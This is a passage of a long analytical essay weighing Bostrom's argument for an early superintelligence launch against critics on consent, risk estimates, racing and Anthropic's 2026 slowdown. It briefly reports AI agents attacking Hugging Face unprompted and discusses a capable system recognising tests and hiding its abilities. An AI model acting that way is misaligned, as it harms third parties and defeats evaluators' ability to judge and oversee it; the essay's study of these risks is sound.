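Bostrom's case against never launching superintelligence withstands a good deal of doubt. If life expectancy is all that matters and the only alternative is never launching, someone who gives the long lives only a 10 percent chance should still accept a 77 percent risk of catastrophe. On the same terms, rejecting a launch with a 10 percent risk requires putting that chance below about 1 in 300. His case for launching soon is weaker, since lowering the chance of long lives from 90 percent to 1 percent lengthens the best wait from months to over a decade.

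The same doubt applies to the deaths that occur while the world waits. We know that 620 million people would die in ten years, but only the deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented count against waiting, and we don't have good evidence of how many that would be.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter from Stellenbosch University, questions the promised benefits of superintelligence in general. It mainly criticizes the proposal to speed up AI development, despite the energy it uses, in the hope that superintelligence will solve climate change. It points out that problems such as climate change and poverty persist partly because many people would have to act against their short-term interests to solve them. A cleverer adviser might not be able to change that. The chapter also argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so a system could be superhuman in some ways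 and still lack what a particular problem requires.

The point about cooperation is a good one, but it applies less to ageing, which is mainly a scientific problem. A treatment would still have to pass trials and reach billions of people, and Bostrom expects this to delay the medical benefits of AI systems just short of superintelligence. But delay alone only slightly weakens his simplest argument. If the treatment arrived 20 years after the launch, the threshold would fall only from 97 to 95 percent.

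The chapter also relies on the weaknesses of AI systems from 2024 and earlier, and forecasters have since found that they badly underestimated progress in AI. It also goes too far in concluding that, without extraordinary evidence, we must assume failure is much more likely than success. Thin evidence is compatible with a wide range of probabilities and is no reason to choose the low end. Even an s of only 1 percent would not by itself rule out a launch, as the table shows.

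Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, gives a different reason for doubt. He argues that it would be hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it would follow them. An obedient system could therefore still fail to deliver what people hoped for.

Readers of the forum version also raised the possibility that only a few people would get the long lives. If one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be 176 years and the threshold would again be 77 percent. But an average can hide the fact that the other nine would be risking their lives for nothing.

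People could instead survive in a state worse than death, perhaps in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Suppose a safe launch has a 10 percent chance of bringing 1,400 good years, a 10 percent chance of bringing 1,400 equally bad years, and otherwise changes nothing. The good and bad years cancel, leaving an 80 percent chance of the 40 good years people have now, which is an expected value of 32 good years. Launching would then be a mistake even with no risk of extinction. As with the reservoir, the answer depends on whether the good outcome is more likely than its opposite, and we have little evidence about either.

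In his working paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. His models support only the weaker claim he made in the forum version, that this is "plausible".

### Leaving out future generations

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He also sets aside digital minds, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and other matters that most people would find strange. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm.

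Leaving out future generations makes a large difference, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if waiting made extinction less likely. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested a much weaker concern for them by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer. With an initial risk of 20 percent, and safety work removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. The risk at launch fell from 19 to about 6 percent, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Every launch date in Bostrom's basic timing table became at least four years later.

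Another commenter based an objection on footnote 21, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the survivors 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy rises from 40 to 42 years in both cases, yet almost everyone would find the second bargain monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first bargain even worse, because the survivors in the second could have descendants.

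Bostrom replied that the simple model is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. However, the paper's table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He also suggested that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. His reply successfully defends the arithmetic, but he concedes that a rise in life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch. Anyone using the model to defend a real decision would also need a moral argument.

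### Consent

In the surgery analogy, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company or government that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. He thinks the companies have an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because they cannot calculate the risk, billions of lives are at stake, and, unlike the driver, they don't ask the people they endanger.

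Whether superintelligence is more like the taxi ride or the operation depends largely on s, which we can't determine from either analogy. If a safe launch would almost certainly prevent people from ageing, they give up a great deal by refusing it, and the operation is the better comparison. If it would probably bring only faster and more convenient versions of things they already have, the taxi ride is the better comparison.

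Häggström admits that requiring every individual's consent would amount to a ban, since any one person could refuse. He asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed public. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he applies this demand to Bostrom's paper, objecting that Bostrom says nothing about consent and arguing that a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree first. He also objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores their other preferences. He guesses that few ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life, but he cites no survey on that question.

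Bostrom had answered similar complaints in the comments below the forum version by saying that an analysis can inform a choice whoever makes it. That is fair, but a patient who learns that surgery would raise her life expectancy can still refuse it. The demand for consent is moral and would apply even if everyone knew the odds. Evidence also matters to consent, because experts disagree so widely that nobody can give people accurate odds for a launch, and at present the public could agree only to a gamble with unknown odds.

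Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that certain assumptions favour an early launch. Bostrom states the limits of his argument in the paper, and philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold. But "swift to harbor" sounds like advice, and people may repeat it without the assumptions.

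The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would tolerate a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns that this figure can't apply separately to each new system, and his warning holds for any rule about acceptable risk. If each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be less than half.

### A future of happy machines

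Some people suspect that AI developers are pursuing a goal other than longer human lives. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, claims that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, whoever experiences it. If AIs could be happier than people and far more numerous, that view could imply giving them nearly all the world's resources.

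The commentary's evidence about what developers believe is weak. It relies heavily on personal and professional ties between people at AI companies and effective altruism, which it calls utilitarian-aligned. Such ties don't show what someone would do if human survival conflicted with the happiness of AIs. It also cites estimates from a single researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and another 5 percent because AIs would be fitter to survive. The writers concede that perhaps none of the people they name would endorse human extinction. They argue that such people might still accept some risk of it, which is possible, but they don't show that anyone at an AI company has made that choice.

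Bostrom's 2026 paper can't support the charge, because in it he counts everyone's death as a total loss and gives no weight to digital minds. But elsewhere, he and the philosopher Carl Shulman have described a compromise in which AIs with a great capacity for happiness get 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep the rest.

Accepting a risk of catastrophe would be much harder to defend for the sake of happy AIs than for the sake of curing disease, because people know what a longer healthy life would be like but not whether an AI can be happy. If a defender multiplies the unknown probability that AIs can be happy by trillions of future minds, the result can outweigh almost any risk to humanity, just as a stranger's promise of an enormous reward could outweigh the value of a wallet.

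### How reliable the probabilities are

Published estimates of the risk vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among specialists. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. These figures cover different periods and outcomes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

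Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes, and a physicist can calculate an asteroid's path from a tested theory. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither comparable records nor such a theory, so they rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing this judgement as a number makes speculation look like measurement.

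Defenders of forecasting answer that people often give useful probabilities for unique events, such as a particular election, and that we can check how well calibrated a forecaster is. So a forecast of a unique event isn't necessarily worthless. But as the 2022 tournament showed, we can't yet use good short-range records to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

Another reply is that the uncertainty also applies to the effects of restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that severe restrictions would probably increase the risk, but someone who rejects probability estimates as unsupported can't be confident about that either. Their more modest advice, to choose policies that would help whether the risk is high or low, is easier to defend.

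The estimated risk also depends on how estimates are combined. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gave a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, while the organisers of an essay contest had treated 7 to 35 percent as a plausible range. Bates argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. But if there is a 60 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is 30 percent, the overall chance of catastrophe is 12.6 percent, even though the risk is probably below 3 percent. Anyone deciding whether to launch needs the overall chance, because it takes into account the possibility that the risk is 30 percent.

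Tests might eventually give better estimates of the risk. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a finished system repeatedly, and a system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80 percent of the time. If we thought a system equally likely to have a risk of 5 or 80 percent, three passes in a row would make the lower figure more than 100 times as likely as the higher one. Häggström's 2025 paper explains why real tests may tell us much less. A capable system might recognise a test and hide what it can do. If a dangerous system passes as often as a safer one, even a hundred passes are no evidence of safety. Testers also can't try every situation a system will meet in use.

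Uncertainty about the risk may not matter to the choice between launching now and never launching, because all the estimates mentioned here are far below Bostrom's threshold of 97 percent. It does matter if the benefits are doubtful. With only a 1 percent chance of long lives, the threshold falls to 25 percent, which is the top of Amodei's range.

They also matter for when to launch. Suppose that a developer knows only that the risk is either 5 or 50 percent, that a safe launch will certainly bring the long lives, and that safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year. In Bostrom's model, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk is 5 percent and to wait a little over nine years if it is 50 percent. With his death rate, the two mistakes are about equally bad. The average person loses about 210 years of life expectancy if the developer launches at once and the risk is 50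 percent, and about 235 if the developer waits and the risk is 5 percent. With the actual death rate of about 0.8 percent, the losses are about 365 years from launching too early and about 46 from waiting needlessly. Even someone who cares only about people alive today would then have a good reason to wait, as long as the research does reduce the risk.

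## Building frontier AI to make it safer, and slowing it down

Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time for safety research, and much of that research happens at the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable current systems). Some of these companies say they build it partly to make it safer. Anthropic has made that case at length, and in autumn 2026 it also began to argue for slower progress. Both policies have immediate drawbacks and benefits that may never come, so anyone who demands good evidence for one has to demand it for the other. A careful company adds to the competition and so speeds up work that might end in catastrophe, while a slowdown delays cures and could let someone less careful take the lead.

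### The case for a careful company at the front

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of AI ending in disaster depends on how people build it. Since many groups can build powerful AI, he thinks a careful company can show that responsible practices work, use them to attract good staff, and thereby push its competitors to adopt them. He calls this the Race to the Top. Its purpose was to make the overall risk lower than it would be without Anthropic.

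The argument for building frontier AI to make it safer depends on three claims: that powerful AI will come whether or not the careful company builds it, that having this company at the frontier makes the outcome better, and that this improvement outweighs the harm from the competition it adds, which speeds up development. All three claims compare our world with one that has no such company, and nobody can observe that other world.

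Suppose that without the company, the world would launch superintelligence with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk. If competition from the company brings the launch forward by one year, the world loses a year of research and the risk rises to about 22 percent. The company must then cut the risk by a tenth to undo the harm. If it makes only its own systems safer, and has a one-in-three chance of building the system that matters, it must make them 30 percent less risky. The argument therefore depends heavily on the company's influence over its competitors.

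Suppose the evidence is consistent with any speed-up from zero to two years and any improvement from zero to 25 percent. The risk with the company could then be anywhere from 15 to about 25 percent, compared with 20 percent without it. As with the reservoir, the evidence doesn't show whether the company raises or lowers the risk.

### What would have happened otherwise

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". The best evidence that it is inevitable is how close the competitors are. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI). If one company dropped out, another would probably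 reach the same point within a year.

But rivals may be close behind partly because they can copy the leader. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba tried to copy the abilities of its model Claude through 151 million exchanges with it. Without a leader to copy, rivals might be much further back than the present gap suggests. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, which makes it harder to argue that either company makes no difference to the pace of development.

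There is good evidence that powerful AI would eventually arrive without the company, but much less evidence that it would arrive at about the same time. The difference matters because any delay would leave more years for safety research.

One argument that a careful developer improves the outcome is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. According to *The Checklist*, a planning essay from inside Anthropic, the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likens using 2023 models to study the dangers of AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is plausible, but researchers can study a frontier model without building one. Staff of the nonprofit METR did so in 2026, when Anthropic let them examine its internal data and interview employees.

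The evidence that Anthropic influences its competitors is mostly anecdotal. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In one public example, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Alberto reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon announced that his company would let evaluators in too. But OpenAI had its own reasons, since AI agents it was testing that summer had attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers, without anyone asking them to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

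A careful company could also influence others for the worse. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who says that Anthropic building AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Nobody has measured this effect either.

Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says the Race to the Top still works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that a company could then set a good example from second place. The objection is serious because it identifies a less dangerous way to pursue the same end. To answer it, Anthropic would have to show how much influence it would lose by falling back, and that this loss would do more harm than speeding up the field.

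Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy. The company has sometimes given up part of its lead, and he says it did so in 2026 by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June. Such choices are evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but they don't show that the world is safer with the company than without it. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show this either, since the worst risks come from systems that nobody has built yet.

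The evidence that AI development is speeding up has become stronger. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If each model helps to build the next, any speedup a competitor causes could compound.

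### Whether AI is a race

A company or country that defends its speed usually says it is in a race it must not lose. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates how people behave from what they have reason to do. If chess champions play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, they aren't in a chess tournament, however hard they play. Similarly, the fact that many groups are trying to build AI quickly doesn't show that speed serves even their own interests. Grace compares them to cities each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy soldiers.

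Whether a country should race depends on how much danger it adds by doing so. Suppose two countries are competing. Winning is worth 100 units to a country, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe is worth −200 to each. If only the rival races, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, so a country that holds back has an expected payoff of −40. If both race, the risk goes up, but each has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. At a risk of 30 percent, racing is worth −25 and is the better choice. At 40 percent it is worth −50, so even a purely selfish country should hold back while its rival races.

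The answer also depends on how bad losing would be. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If losing to such a state counts as 100 units of harm, holding back is worth −120, and racing is better unless it raises the risk above 60 percent. A defender of racing therefore needs evidence about both the added danger and the rival's likely conduct, and the claim that rivals are racing too is evidence of neither.

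Grace points out that people use the idea of a race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and to give up on persuading rivals to slow down. People did both in September. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". These statements make an agreement look unlikely, but they don't show that either country would be worse off with one.

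### The resignations of autumn 2026

Some people inside the companies no longer believed the case for building. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and told reporters that the leading companies were developing AI irresponsibly fast. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he warned of human extinction, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called OpenAI's culture "broken". On October 8 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

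OpenAI answered Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* within days of Coxon's resignation and conceded part of the complaint, writing that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. His other reasons for changing his mind were the growing use of AI to build AI and the attack on Hugging Face. In November he repeated that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable", and said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice if that happens.

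An employee who stays often makes a smaller version of the company's argument, that someone less careful would otherwise take the job. The evidence for it is just as thin. A careful person may prevent mistakes by staying, but may also help the company work faster and make it look more responsible than it is. Leaving can inform the public. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that well-known musicians shared Coxon's post. But people who leave can no longer see what the company is doing, and if all the worried staff go, those who remain may be less likely to report a problem.

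Häggström suspects that Amodei's reasoning serves his wish for glory more than it serves profit. Outsiders can't test this, and Anthropic also has financial interests, since its stock market debut in November raised $81 billion. As with the minister who would gain from the dams, this is a reason to have people without a stake check the evidence.

### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities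 work to safety and fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable.

The next day, Lifland (2026) gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The project's model implied that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. Anthropic had delayed one training run but continued its research, so it could still find better methods during the delay and use them in January.

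The AI Futures Project's model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, counted as extra computing power. It estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach milestones such as replacing a company's programmers, and how much AI speeds up its own development along the way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say their original way of setting the first milestone has "huge weaknesses". It relies on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, and nobody knows what length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

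These forecasts have changed a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Cotra's 2020 report, which also used effective compute, gave a median date of 2050 for roughly human-level AI. In November 2026 Cotra wrote that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. An estimate of two or three days therefore sounds more precise than it is, though the delay in capabilities is probably much shorter than six weeks.

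Lifland offers the figure only as a measure of how far the pause delays capabilities. It leaves out the value of what Anthropic does with the time, and any effect on other companies or on legislation. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and general safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Three more days of research would lower it to about 19.98 percent. If better security made a dangerous model harder to steal, and so lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the reduction would be almost six times as large.

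Outsiders can't easily check even whether the delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic's October filing for investors had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement there could have legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

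### Longer pauses and how they could backfire

Amodei believes an extra year or two, used well, would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that would take many years. He would have the United States pause as soon as possible, show China it is serious, and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A, a proposal from his group, would delay superintelligence until 2040.

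Slowing down could do great harm. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a delay would postpone those cures. As in Bostrom's timing models, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on a forecast of how fast safety research will lower the risk. Suppose there is a 20 percent risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. If a year of research removes a tenth of that risk, waiting a year prevents about 160 million deaths on average. If the research removes only 3 percent of it, waiting prevents about 48 million. That is fewer than the 62 million people who die each year, so the delay could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

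A pause need not take away the AI that people already have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but keep current applications available. Semafor's *View* argues that existing systems could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. The only loss would then be the cures that need more capable AI, though these may be the most valuable.

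Pauses can also backfire. Amodei warns that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them, which he regards as a serious threat to national security. But if Chinese companies progress partly by copying American models, they would slow down too. Someone who argues that AI would come just as fast without Anthropic can't also claim that Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying Anthropic. An advocate of a pause has the opposite difficulty, because the more rivals depend on the leader, the safer a pause is and the less a treaty matters.

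Another danger of a pause is that progress catches up afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models. In one, a company that resumes training continues at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays its capabilities by a year. In the other, it quickly reaches the level it would have had without the pause. The outcome would probably be somewhere between the two, but nobody knows where. If the company makes up half the lost time, a one-year pause delays its capabilities by only six months, and the world may then have to cope with a sudden jump in them.

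A pause can also come too early. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that an early pause wastes time that would be more useful later and keeps people from learning when the dangerous period will begin. He prefers limits that governments can tighten or loosen, such as a cap on computing power that rises each year. Amodei made a similar objection to the pause proposed in 2023, but thinks today's models give researchers plenty to study.

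### Acting without knowing the date

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell offers a minimal argument for taking the danger seriously. Superintelligence will probably arrive eventually, and we can't be confident that humanity would long survive it. Even a 1 percent chance that it arrives within a decade is a credible risk, and credible near-term risks of extinction deserve urgent research and precautions.

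A commenter replied that the chance of superintelligence coming soon was far below 1 percent, and that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. Recent progress has weakened both objections, because AI now speeds up its own development and researchers have current systems to study. A better objection is that the same reasoning would seem to justify haste when there is a 1 percent chance of an enormous benefit. Chappell's argument works best for measures that sacrifice little compared with what is at stake. He leaves open which precautions to take, so someone who accepts his argument could still oppose a long pause.

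In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that plans for advanced AI should fit a wide range of arrival dates. He gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong, with an 80 percent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He warns officials against planning for whichever credible date they prefer, and compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to end, because it will probably last until it is too late to prepare.

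Ord recommends hedging against advanced AI arriving early, when the world will be least prepared, while supporting work that takes years to produce results, such as training researchers. Some measures look good only on a short timeline. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China so that American companies have room to slow down. Ord points out that such controls may have backfired by 2035, because they will have given China thirteen years of incentive to build its own chip industry.

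Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, propose starting with measures that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. One is fixing security flaws, which protects a company from thieves today and makes it harder to steal a dangerous model later. Another is giving outside evaluators access, which a company can end if it proves useless. Within months, the evaluators can report whether the company's safety measures work. They would help whether the company keeps building or slows down, since they could also check that a promised pause is real.

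A short waiting period is easy to reverse too, and it can delay some automation by longer than the wait itself. Lifland's group estimates that if companies waited 14 days before using each new model to develop the next, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These forecasts are very uncertain, but companies could shorten the wait if it proved unnecessary.

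Training a far more capable model is harder to undo. A company can delete the model, but it can't recall stolen copies or make competitors forget that such a model is possible. The best reason to build one is that it would give researchers something new to study, but they could often learn more from today's models first. A long international halt is reversible in principle, though governments would need years to develop ways to check that everyone is complying. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter asking the government to help develop those methods before anyone has agreed to a halt.

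Either side could also say in advance what would change its mind. London's planners did this for the Thames Barrier by setting a limit on how often it should close. Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI looks impossible, but his promise doesn't include a test result that would show this. Lifland wants to prevent the most dangerous systems until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely, but without a test for that condition, no one can tell when a pause should end.
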